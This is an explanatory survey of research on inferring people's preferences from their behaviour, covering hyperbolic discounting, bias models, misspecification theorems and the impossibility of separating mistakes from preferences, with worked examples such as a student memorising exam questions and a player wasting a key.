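Even a complete record of someone's behaviour can favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An observer that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. If it gives the boring task a 99 per cent chance every day, it assigns the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. Another observer understands the goal but is a little unsure how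 the person will pursue it, and gives a 94 per cent chance to what they actually do each day. It assigns the record a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021, so the evidence favours the wrong explanation by nearly two to one. At 95 per cent a day, the evidence would favour the right one. At 94 per cent, a record that stopped on day 99 would favour the wrong explanation by about 170 to one.

A record of ordinary days may not show whether someone does a boring task for pleasure or to reach a later goal. A short cut to the goal on day 50 would clearly distinguish the two explanations, because only someone who enjoyed the task would ignore it, but the record may contain no such short cut. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to object that the way people do the task reveals their purpose, since someone who studied for pleasure would not keep to the examinable chapters. But a model that is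 closer to the truth doesn't always predict better. They give an example from language modelling, where programs that treated a sentence as a string of words had predicted the next word better than programs built on its grammatical structure.

### Alice's paper and a stop for donuts

Procrastination can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it has a utility of −1 for her, and the finished paper brings her a utility of 2.5 the next day. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing each utility by one plus the delay in days. Writing it today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 to her, and writing it tomorrow is worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33, so she waits. Tomorrow she makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last day she can't wait any longer, so she writes it, because 0.25 is better than nothing.

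Steinhardt and Evans simulated two observers of Alice, who put off writing a paper for six days and wrote it on the last day. The first assumed that she chose as well as possible apart from random slips. Such a person would write the paper on the first day or never, so after six days this observer was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she wrote it, the observer attributed all her behaviour to randomness, and its estimate of the paper's value to her returned roughly to where it had started. If the record had ended after six days, the error would have remained. The second observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

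The observer that did better here considers a person's wants and biases together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already built one in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). It takes many combinations of what a person likes, what they believe, how steeply they discount future rewards and how often they make mistakes, and calculates how well each combination explains what they did.

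In one example, a man walking towards a vegetarian café stops to eat at a donut shop just before he gets there. He passed up a nearer branch of the same shop, so he probably didn't set out for donuts. The program infers that either he chooses very erratically or he gave in to a temptation he hadn't foreseen. If he gave in, he must value the café more than the donuts, since he headed for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Someone who did foresee the temptation might take a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. An observer that assumed people take the shortest route would find this detour hard to explain.

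Given a person who ate donuts twice and reached the café once by the long way round, the program put the probability that they preferred the café at 59 per cent. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred that they preferred donuts. Of 50 people shown the same three lunches, 54 per cent said the person preferred the café. That is too close to half to show that most people would make the same inference as the program, but it suggests that many don't simply count which option a person chose more often.

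People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker preferred the café, and they rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, more often said that the walker preferred one branch to the other or didn't know which places were open. Evans and colleagues judged their program by how well it agreed with these people, but they recognise that a better standard is needed because people can misread one another too.

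The man in these examples knows what he likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best. Suppose an observer assumes only that she improves, meaning that the average amount she loses by not choosing her favourite shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what her favourite is, and a good guess is whatever she chose last. But the researchers prove that this assumption isn't enough to learn how much she values everything else, such as whether she likes comedies almost as much as thrillers or hates them.

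If the observer also assumes that her estimates of her own tastes approach the truth, and that she acts on them by the Boltzmann formula, it can learn how much she values each option. It learns more this way, but it will be misled if the extra assumption is false. Both results also require many choices. A viewer may choose hundreds of films, but few people choose enough careers for an observer to assume that the latest one is the best for them.

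### When short sight tells an observer more

An observer can often learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows how the person departs from rationality. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short planning horizons, steep discounting, optimism and loss aversion. In 20 small random environments, every bias except loss aversion had some setting at which an observer with the right model of the person's planning learnt more than it could from a rational person.

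Mistakes can show an observer how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A perfect chooser always takes the better option, whether it is slightly or far better, but someone who makes more mistakes when the options are close in value reveals how close they are. Short planning horizons can help for another reason. In one simulation, a person could walk round a hole to a large reward or take a smaller one nearby. A far-sighted person always went to the large reward, so an observer learnt nothing about the value of the small one. A short-sighted person took the small reward if it was worth anything to them, so their choice showed whether they valued it.

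In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues tested how well an observer could infer which of four possible sets of preferences a driver had. They measured this by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the correct set. Lower is better, and an observer that learns nothing scores 1.39. When the simulated drivers planned seven steps ahead, they all merged between two other cars regardless of their preferences, and the observer scored 1.38. When they planned three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the observer scored 0.69, about the same as if it had narrowed four possibilities to two.

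This is less encouraging for an observer interested in long-run objectives. In both examples, short-sighted behaviour showed how much the person valued something within their planning horizon, either a nearby reward or immediate speed. The walker in the two-door room is also short-sighted, but the observer wants to know what he values beyond the door, which is outside his planning horizon.

In these simulations, an observer that assumed Boltzmann choice when the person had some other bias could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour altogether. In the two-door example, suppose the walker goes left without considering his goal, and is equally likely to want G or H. The whole-route observer, 95 per cent sure of H, scores 3.09 when he wants G and 0.05 when he wants H, an average of 1.57 (lower is better). An observer that ignored the walk and kept its even odds would score 0.69 every time.

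In many cases the observer needed to know the kind of bias but not its strength. An observer that mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. This helps because the two can be hard to distinguish from behaviour. But all the people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't have tested the inferences on real people without already knowing what those people wanted.

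Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) have since tried a related idea in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, using data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway. Their program allows for people planning only a limited way ahead, and further in some situations than in others. In episodes held back for testing, it correctly predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers'. A standard method that assumes people plan to the end correctly predicted 55 and 63 per cent.

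In these tasks, the better planner model improved the predictions, but the reward function it inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the conclusion about what people wanted changed little. Misspecifying the planner may therefore do less harm to inferences about real people than the simulations suggest. However, the drivers in this study planned 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead, and they were all playing for a score that rewarded progress and punished collisions. Such a task leaves little room for the kind of conflict between a subgoal and a distant objective that misled the whole-route observer.

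### How small an error can matter

Every planner model is wrong to some extent, so it helps to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) studied this mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for an observer with unlimited data. They first counted an error as harmless if the inferred reward function had the same best policies as the true one. By that standard, an observer that assumes perfect choice can't tolerate any error in its model, but one that assumes Boltzmann choice will succeed with anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the exact pattern of their slips.

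This condition separates random mistakes from systematic ones. Ines, the student with the anatomy exam, meets it if, when reading is the better choice, she usually reads and sometimes watches a series. The walker fails it because he takes the worse door for reaching G 88 per cent of the time, which is why watching him for eight days didn't help the whole-route observer.

Skalse and Abate also considered a stricter standard, under which the inferred reward function must rank all policies in the same order as the true one. An observer that assumes Boltzmann choice can be wrong about β and still meet this standard, but it can't be wrong about anything else. Under either standard, the observer must know exactly how the person discounts the future and what their actions lead to. Skalse and Abate expected that an observer with nearly the right discount rate would still learn nearly the right reward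 function, but they left that question for later.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a small error in an observer's assumptions can lead to a large error in the reward function it infers. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. If the observer's discount rate is even slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about what actions lead to.

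A small error about someone's discount rate can lead to a large error about what she values. Suppose a woman can borrow 900 now and repay 1,000 next year, and she gives next year's money 0.9 times the weight of this year's. The repayment feels like 900 to her, so she is indifferent and borrows half the time. An observer that assumes a weight of 0.91 values the repayment at 910 and predicts that she will refuse. To explain why she often accepts, it infers that borrowing itself is worth 10 to her. If everything else she is choosing between is worth about 1, this supposed liking for debt outweighs all of it. Any error in the discount rate can have this effect if the loan is large enough.

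Small errors in measuring behaviour can matter as much. If two options differ in value by 0.01 and β = 1, a person picks the better one 50.25 per cent of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 choices to be reasonably sure which option was better. A mistake would do little harm if the person hardly cared which option she got, but someone who cared a great deal and chose very carelessly could leave the same record.

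These theorems show that the observer has no guarantee against large errors, not that large errors are common. Chan and colleagues' more reassuring finding, that a roughly correct model is often good enough, comes from simulations in which the observer chose from a short list of possible reward functions that always included the true one. The list had 64 reward functions in the random environments and 4 in the driving task. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, including strange ones such as the liking for debt. They suggest that ruling some out in advance might restore a guarantee, provided the true one remains. An observer of someone's whole life would have to draw up the list of possible reward functions itself.

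When people discount hyperbolically, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of their reward function to determine which policy would be best for them, even when the observer has the right planner model. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

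## Whether behaviour alone can separate a mistake from a preference

So far the observer has used a planner model, good or bad, to infer what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer without such a model cannot learn from a person's behaviour both what they want and how they go about getting it, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

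A person's behaviour can be modelled with a planner, a function that takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The person's biases, habits and limited foresight all belong to the planner, and everything they want belongs to the reward function. If a planner p turns a reward function R into the observed policy π, so that p(R) = π, then the pair (p, R) is a possible explanation of the person's behaviour, but far too many pairs pass this test.

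### Four explanations of one student

Suppose that Ines, the student with the anatomy exam, always prepares by memorising old questions. As before, this takes her three evenings now and nine evenings of catching up next year, while learning how the heart works would take five evenings now and four next year. She keeps pursuing the subgoal of passing the next exam in a way that takes twelve evenings overall instead of nine. Each row of the table gives an explanation for this.

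| How she plans | What she wants | Why she memorises |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only as far as the next exam | As few evenings of study as possible | 3 evenings look better than 5 |
| Weighs all the consequences correctly | Few evenings, but memorising is worth 4 evenings to her | 12 − 4 = 8 is better than 9 |
| Always picks what is worst for her | Many evenings, but memorising is as bad as losing 4 of them | 12 − 4 = 8 is worse than 9 |
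| Memorises regardless of what she wants | Anything at all | She would do it in any case |

In the first row she is making a mistake, and a helper should suggest that she learn how the heart works. In the second she is getting what she wants, and a helper should find her more old questions. The third row, which looks absurd, comes from reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the second. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R. This works for any explanation, so behaviour alone can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

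For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always follows the policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

A helper also can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function. Suppose a helper must give Ines one of two things, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. The one it picks may be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other method guarantees a smaller one.

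### Why more data does not help

When two explanations fit the facts, a scientist usually looks for a situation where their predictions differ. The explanations in the first two rows of the table would predict different choices if memorising led to twelve evenings of catching up instead of nine. A student who looked only as far as the exam would still memorise, but one who valued memorising at four evenings would switch, because 15 − 4 = 11 is worse than 9.

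If Ines still memorises, the observer can discard the second row, but can replace it with a student who correctly foresees next year's evenings of catching up and doesn't mind them until they come. This student would make the same choice as Ines however many evenings lay ahead. The observer still can't tell whether Ines cares about those evenings but fails to take them into account, or foresees them and doesn't yet care.

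Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies after the observer sees what a person does in a new situation, because the observer can add that behaviour to her policy. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows her complete policy, so the observer could learn nothing more by watching her.

This also affects tests of whether a taxi driver who goes home once he has made $300 is making a mistake. Changing his hours after seeing what he could have earned suggests that he was, but only if we assume that information helps people get what they want. That assumption is very reasonable, but the driver's behaviour doesn't establish it, because a planner that used the figures to work against him could produce the same change.

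### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face data that fit endless theories, most of them silly. They usually discard the silly ones by preferring simpler theories, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this rule fails to separate mistakes from preferences. They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

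An explanation of a person's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function, and a short program can recover the person's policy by running the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest available. One is that the person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless. Another is that they always choose the action with the largest immediate reward, and get a reward of 1 only for the actions the policy prescribes.

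Suppose the shortest program for Ines's policy is a million bits long, and an absurd explanation of her behaviour needs a hundred more. An explanation her friends would accept might need ten thousand more, to record which of her habits are mistakes and how serious each is. A common form of the simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so the sensible explanation would start out far less probable than the absurd one. Observing more of her behaviour could never close the gap, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

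Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they point to how much detail it would need. It would have to include, for example, that people will pay more or less for something after thinking about an irrelevant number, and that this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. One could object that Ines's brain really contains something like wants and something like a planner, so the sensible explanation might also be the shortest way to write down her policy. The choice would then depend on a difference in length of a hundred bits or so, which varies with the programming language. Even then, reversing the signs of the sensible explanation would add almost nothing to its length.

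They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an observer could use one absurd explanation for half of all situations and another for the rest.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, which only makes the observer's task easier. It also assumes that the planner could be any function from reward functions to policies, and that the observer has no evidence besides behaviour. The argument about simplicity depends on using a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, since someone could design a language that expressed the sensible explanation in a single character.

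People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from behaviour. One might be that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) also credits the impossibility result to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote about it in 2015. An observer that already knows how a person would act in every situation only has to work out where those actions depart from what the person wants, so the hard part is modelling the person's errors.

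### A robot that turns on the radio

If behaviour can't settle the question, the observer could try to examine the agent's internal workings. In Armstrong's example, a robot has to put block A into storage, but block B is in the way. The top level of its program sets the goal of gripping A. A lower level computes that B has to move first and passes the job of gripping B to the level below. That level turns on the radio and then grips B. The robot moves B aside, grips A and puts it away.

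In one version of the program, the lowest level has a single goal, holding B, and lists two ways to achieve it: turning on the radio, perhaps because the vibrations once shook the block loose, and closing the gripper. It tries the radio, detects that it still isn't holding B, and closes the gripper. In the other version, the lowest level has two goals, holding B and enjoyment, and it turns on the radio for enjoyment. The robot moves the same way in both versions, but turning on the radio is a mistaken attempt to get hold of B in the first and serves a separate goal in the second.

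An experimenter could distinguish between these two programs by starting the robot with B already in its gripper. The first program would leave the radio off because it had already achieved its goal, while the second would still turn it on. But the test would fail if the candidates included a third program that wrongly treated the radio as necessary for keeping hold of B, because that program, like the second, would turn the radio on in both situations.

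Reading the code would identify the mistake in the first program, as long as the labels mean what they seem to mean. A programmer can call a variable "enjoyment" even if the robot doesn't enjoy anything. It is even harder to work out what the activity in a person's brain represents.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a human example in which a poker player, Alice, has a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, bets very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the winning pair. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but calling is a sensible way to pursue either. An observer that could see how she estimated her chances would know which aim she had.

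The second robot program remains puzzling even after an observer has read every line. The radio is clearly deliberate, but the robot as a whole might want to store A, to play music, or some mixture of the two, and Armstrong thinks the code doesn't settle which. The lowest level could be seen as an employee who likes music and is carrying out a manager's instructions, or as an urge that the rest of a person disowns. If another part of the program reviewed the robot's work and kept recommending that the enjoyment goal be deleted, Armstrong would see that as a reason to say the robot only wants to store A.

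Ines may be doing her last ten practice questions because she believes they will help her pass, or because reaching forty has become a goal of its own. In the second case, even if we knew exactly how the target works in her mind, we would still have to decide whether it is part of what she wants.

### Changing the situation

An observer that can choose the situations a person faces will learn much more than one that waits for them to arise. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much more, for a person who always chooses perfectly and whose discount rate the observer knows. In one of their examples, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. They may value only x, or also a square y on the way. The experimenter can move the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. If the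 person then goes to y, they must value y.

An experimenter with complete control over the situation can measure how much a person values every outcome. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first has the person choose between pairs of outcomes to find the best and the worst. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. If the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1, an outcome that is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best is worth 0.7. Because one experiment can test many outcomes at once, the experimenter could measure the values of a thousand outcomes to within 0.01 in fewer than thirty experiments. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each would not change the person's choices.

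Experiments like these can also show whether someone values a subgoal for itself, which her ordinary choices may not reveal. Suppose two students each have an even chance of passing an exam, and the effort of preparing counts as −2 for each. A student who passes is sure to qualify as a nurse if she carries on. Ines values only qualifying, which is worth 10 to her, so preparing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. The other student gets 3 just from sitting the exam and 4 from qualifying, but would lose 6 if she passed and then gave up nursing. Preparing is worth 3 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 3 to her as well. Once they have passed, each student is better off by 10 if she carries on than if she gives up. They will therefore behave identically in this situation, even though the second student values the exam itself.

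If the pass rate falls to one in ten, preparing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to Ines, so she stops. It is worth 3 + 0.1 × 4 − 2 = 1.4 to the other student, who carries on. An observer that had seen them only under the old pass rate could not have predicted this difference.

The general rule behind the example appears in a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Choose any number h for each situation. If r is a reward function, then

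new reward = r + γ × (expected h of the next situation) − h of the present situation

leads to the same behaviour, where γ (gamma) is the weight the person gives to the next step compared with the present one. In the example, γ is 1, and h is 6 for a student who has passed and 0 in every other situation. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows γ, the planner and the odds of every outcome, and it does so "regardless of how rich the data is", as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) puts it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with a continuous range of situations and actions. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an observer could even assign any value it liked to each situation, and exactly one reward function would then explain the person's policy.

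Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover a person's reward function, up to an added constant, by seeing how the person behaves in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount rates. The result holds if the person chooses roughly as the Boltzmann formula describes and the observer knows the discount rates.

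Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, dropped that last condition. They simulated several people who wanted the same things but discounted the future at different, unknown rates. In a small test problem with two people, some reward function explained the behaviour perfectly for every pair of discount rates they tried. About 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. When they added a third person, only the true discount rates fitted, and the same was true in two other test problems with three people.

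This is encouraging, but Yao and colleagues leave open when it holds in general. Rawat and Rust cite the paper as showing that people with different horizons reveal both their rewards and their discount rates, but that claim is stronger than these small examples support. It would also be hard to find three real people who want exactly the same things and differ only in how much weight they give the future.

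All these results assume that, apart from discounting and random slips, people choose well according to their own preferences. If Ines never looked beyond the next exam, Amin and Singh's experimenter would conclude that next year's evenings had no value for her. Varying the situation can therefore show that those evenings don't affect her choices, but someone still has to decide whether she is overlooking them or doesn't value them.

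### Learning how people err

Psychologists can get round this difficulty by studying tasks where they already know what people want. In the planning experiments with spiders' webs and maps, participants played for points or money. The researchers assumed that people wanted more of both, so they could attribute the shortfall to their planning. Economists can do the same outside the laboratory. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and inferred servers' beliefs about their chances from where they served.

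An observer could start from what such research has found about how people plan. People often choose the best way to reach a subgoal without considering what comes after it, which makes the first explanation of Ines's memorising more plausible. But the research describes what is common, and some students do like memorising. Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss the resource-rational approach, which treats many biases as good uses of limited thinking time. They doubt that it would reveal what people want, because an observer would have to reconstruct the environments in which human minds evolved and assume that people's goals are the same as evolution's.

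Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. They imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work, but an observer that allows only for random slips can't tell whether he did that or overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. If the observer blamed hyperbolic discounting, it might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that he could write it again.

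One study trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes across a grid. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. To get round the impossibility theorem, the researchers first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This wasn't enough, because someone who pursues a goal R well in every task behaves just like someone who pursues its opposite, −R, badly in every task. So they also assumed either that the person plans almost optimally or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

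Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out the planner that always does the worst thing. But it also favours the explanation that Ines weighs everything correctly and likes memorising over the explanation that she fails to look ahead. The more regularly a person makes a mistake, the more an observer who assumes this will tend to treat it as a preference.

Using tasks with known rewards avoids that problem, but it relies more on people planning the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The experiments on planning depth support their caution, because people looked further ahead when a puzzle required it. A student who plans eight gems ahead in a phone game, for example, may still choose her courses one year at a time.

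Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact planning program, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases. Better networks may have reduced the loss of accuracy since 2019, but they can't remove the need for the assumptions.

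### Asking the person

It would be easier to ask Ines whether she likes memorising. If she says she hates it and regretted it last year when she had to catch up, most people would conclude that she was making a mistake. The theorem still applies to her answers, because speaking is also behaviour, and some planner would make her say these things whatever she wanted. The observer therefore has to assume that what people say about their wants is usually true. This is another normative assumption, though most people would accept it more readily than the assumption that everyone acts in their own best interests.

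A more practical worry is that the answers are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their values, and people often fail to notice their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we can't simply adopt a person's own assessment of how rational they are.

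An observer could still learn from Ines's unstable answers by asking her on different days and in different words, and giving more weight to what she says consistently. It could also ask both before and after she chooses, since a bad result can make someone regret a sensible decision. Suppose she says in September that she wants to understand the heart, memorises old questions in October, and says the following year that she wishes she hadn't. An observer that trusts her words will call the memorising a mistake, while one that trusts her actions will suspect that she was only saying what students are supposed to say.

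## Methods that model how a person plans

An observer has to assume something about how people plan, so researchers have tried to find better assumptions than that mistakes are random. The Boltzmann formula describes a person who knows what every option is worth and sometimes picks the wrong one. The methods below instead model the person as a program that does a limited amount of search, or that pursues one subgoal after another. The observer then looks for the goals that would have made such a program act as the person did. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the program is itself an assumption that behaviour can't prove, but the program is specific enough for researchers to test how well it predicts people.

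### The player who wastes his key

A player in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. Each key works only once. He picks up a key, walks past the door to a red gem, ignores two more keys, and opens the first door on the way to the blue gem. One key isn't enough to reach it, and now he can't get any gem. Someone watching would probably say he wanted the blue gem and hadn't thought it through.

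*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an observer that reaches the same conclusion. It models the player as planning in bursts. When he has no plan left, or finds himself somewhere his plan didn't predict, he draws a search budget, which is the number of places he will examine before moving. He searches outwards from where he is, favouring places with a low total when the steps to get there are added to a rough guess of the remaining distance to the gem. When the budget runs out, he heads for the last place he selected and plans again when he arrives. In the wasted-key case, the guess ignores locked doors, so places near the blue gem look promising even if he can't get from them to the gem.

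The budget varies from burst to burst. With the researchers' usual settings, each place he examines has a one-in-twenty chance of a setback, and he stops searching at the second setback. He examines 38 places on average, but in about one burst out of eight he examines ten or fewer.

The observer's method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, takes as inputs the map, the rules, a list of possible goals and the player's moves as they arrive. It has five steps:

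1. Create a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a goal with an empty plan.
2. Before each new move, run the planner to extend any plan that has run out.
3. Lower the weight of every hypothesis that put the player in the wrong place.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the lightest.
5. At the same point, try changing some hypotheses, either by giving them a new goal or by replanning from about where they went wrong, and use a rule based on probability to decide whether to keep each change.

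The output is a probability for each goal, equal to the share of the total weight held by hypotheses with that goal. Because the player plans as he goes, the observer can do the same instead of working out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

A simplified calculation shows why the wasted key is informative. Suppose the player is equally likely to want the red gem or the blue gem, and must examine more than 50 places to discover that he needs the other keys. With the budgets above, a player who wants the blue gem stops before then, and wastes the key, with probability 0.74. A player who wants the red gem has no reason to open this door, so suppose he does so with probability 0.02. Seeing the key wasted then raises the observer's probability for blue from 50 per cent to 0.74/0.76, or 97 per cent. An observer that assumed the player foresaw everything would find the move equally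 senseless for either gem and learn nothing from it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their observer with two others on this route. One assumed Boltzmann choice. It favoured the red gem both before and after the player wasted his key. Once the key was wasted, no gem was reachable and this observer's probabilities stopped changing. The other assumed that people can always still reach their goal and are less likely to take longer routes. It had ruled out the red gem before the mistake, but afterwards it went back to giving all three gems equal probability.

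The Boltzmann observer made its mistake because it discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, which made moving towards a distant gem worth hardly more than moving away from it. Suppose one gem is 5 steps away and another 30, each is worth 1 on arrival, and β = 5. If the player can step either towards both gems or away from both, the formula gives the step towards them a probability of 65 per cent if he wants the near gem and 51 per cent if he wants the far one. A step that brings him equally closer to both therefore counts as evidence that he wants the near one. An observer like this would be biased against any aim that lies years away.

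### Agreement with people, and accuracy

In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge a player's goal at regular points along ten routes, six of which included detours or failures. The new observer's probabilities correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer. On one route, the player turned back to fetch a second key that he needed only for the blue gem. Both the participants and the new observer switched to blue when he turned round. The Boltzmann observer kept a high probability on the yellow gem because, under its model, the return trip could still be a series of slips. The sample was small, and the correlation measures agreement with the participants' judgements, not their accuracy.

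The researchers measured accuracy on simulated players whose goals they knew. Some players planned perfectly, and others used the planner described above. The table shows how often the true goal came out as most probable after a quarter and after three quarters of the route. The Boltzmann observer had an unrealistic advantage in this comparison, because the researchers gave it the routes in advance to help it calculate the value of each move.

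| Task | Possible goals | Plan search, at one quarter | Boltzmann, at one quarter | Plan search, at three quarters | Boltzmann, at three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

When the Boltzmann observer was given the routes in advance, plan search was better early on in three of the four tasks, but the Boltzmann observer was better in all four by the later point. Without the routes, the Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing in the gem and server tasks, because it couldn't finish its calculations. It still did better than plan search late in the taxi task, which is small enough to solve completely.

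The accuracy figures also leave out the method's fifth step, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed to interpret failed plans but found hard to tune and sometimes slow. The wasted key is therefore a demonstration on a chosen example, and the table doesn't show how often the method would interpret such failures correctly.

Five people also played two of the games, 30 rounds each. Three quarters of the way through, the observer ranked their true goal first 79 per cent of the time with the gems and 73 per cent with the word blocks, even though nobody had fitted the planner to them. The observer did less well with simulated players who were much more short-sighted than it assumed. When they examined about 8 places per burst instead of 38, its accuracy with the gems fell from 73 to 53 per cent.

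Limited search is also only one way people plan badly. The walker who leaves a room by the nearest door doesn't consider how far each door is from his goal, whereas the player in this model always has at least a rough estimate of the distance left. If that estimate were accurate, an observer using the model would expect someone who wanted goal G to take the right-hand door. It would therefore favour goal H when it saw the walker go left, as the whole-route observer did.

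Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their observer chooses from a short list of goals and treats each one as final. It can look past the immediate subgoal, the key, and infer that the person wants the gem, but it can't infer why they want it. To apply the method to Ines, the student with the anatomy exam, someone would have to write down her possible careers and how tonight's reading leads to each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building hierarchies of goals into the method as a next step.

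### Estimating how long someone thinks

The second approach estimates each person's search budget. A person might walk to an orange star when the route is easy to find, but settle for a blue star when finding a route to the orange one takes more thought, even though the walk is just as long. The Boltzmann formula depends only on what the options are worth, so it predicts the same choice both times. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use this example to argue that an observer should estimate how much computing a person does before choosing.

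The inputs are records of choices by one or more people, a search procedure that can stop at any point and still give an answer, and a reward function whose numbers are unknown. For every recorded choice, the observer runs the search to its maximum length and notes what a person would have done if they had stopped after one step, two steps and so on. The predicted probability of an action is then

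P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action, given that budget and the rewards)

where the sum runs over all the budgets. The observer adjusts the rewards and the probability of each budget until the recorded choices are as likely as possible. Its output is an estimate of what the people want, together with a spread of budgets for each person or group. Trying twenty budgets takes hardly longer than trying one, because a search of twenty steps passes through all the shorter ones on the way.

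Suppose a woman has a budget of 5 search steps on six days out of ten and 20 on the other four. On an easy map, she needs 3 steps to find the orange star, so she goes there every day. On a hard map she needs 12, so she goes there on four days out of ten and to the blue star on the other six. From both maps together, an observer could work out that she prefers the orange star but often doesn't find a way to it, and could help her with a hint. From the hard map alone, it might conclude that she slightly prefers the blue one.

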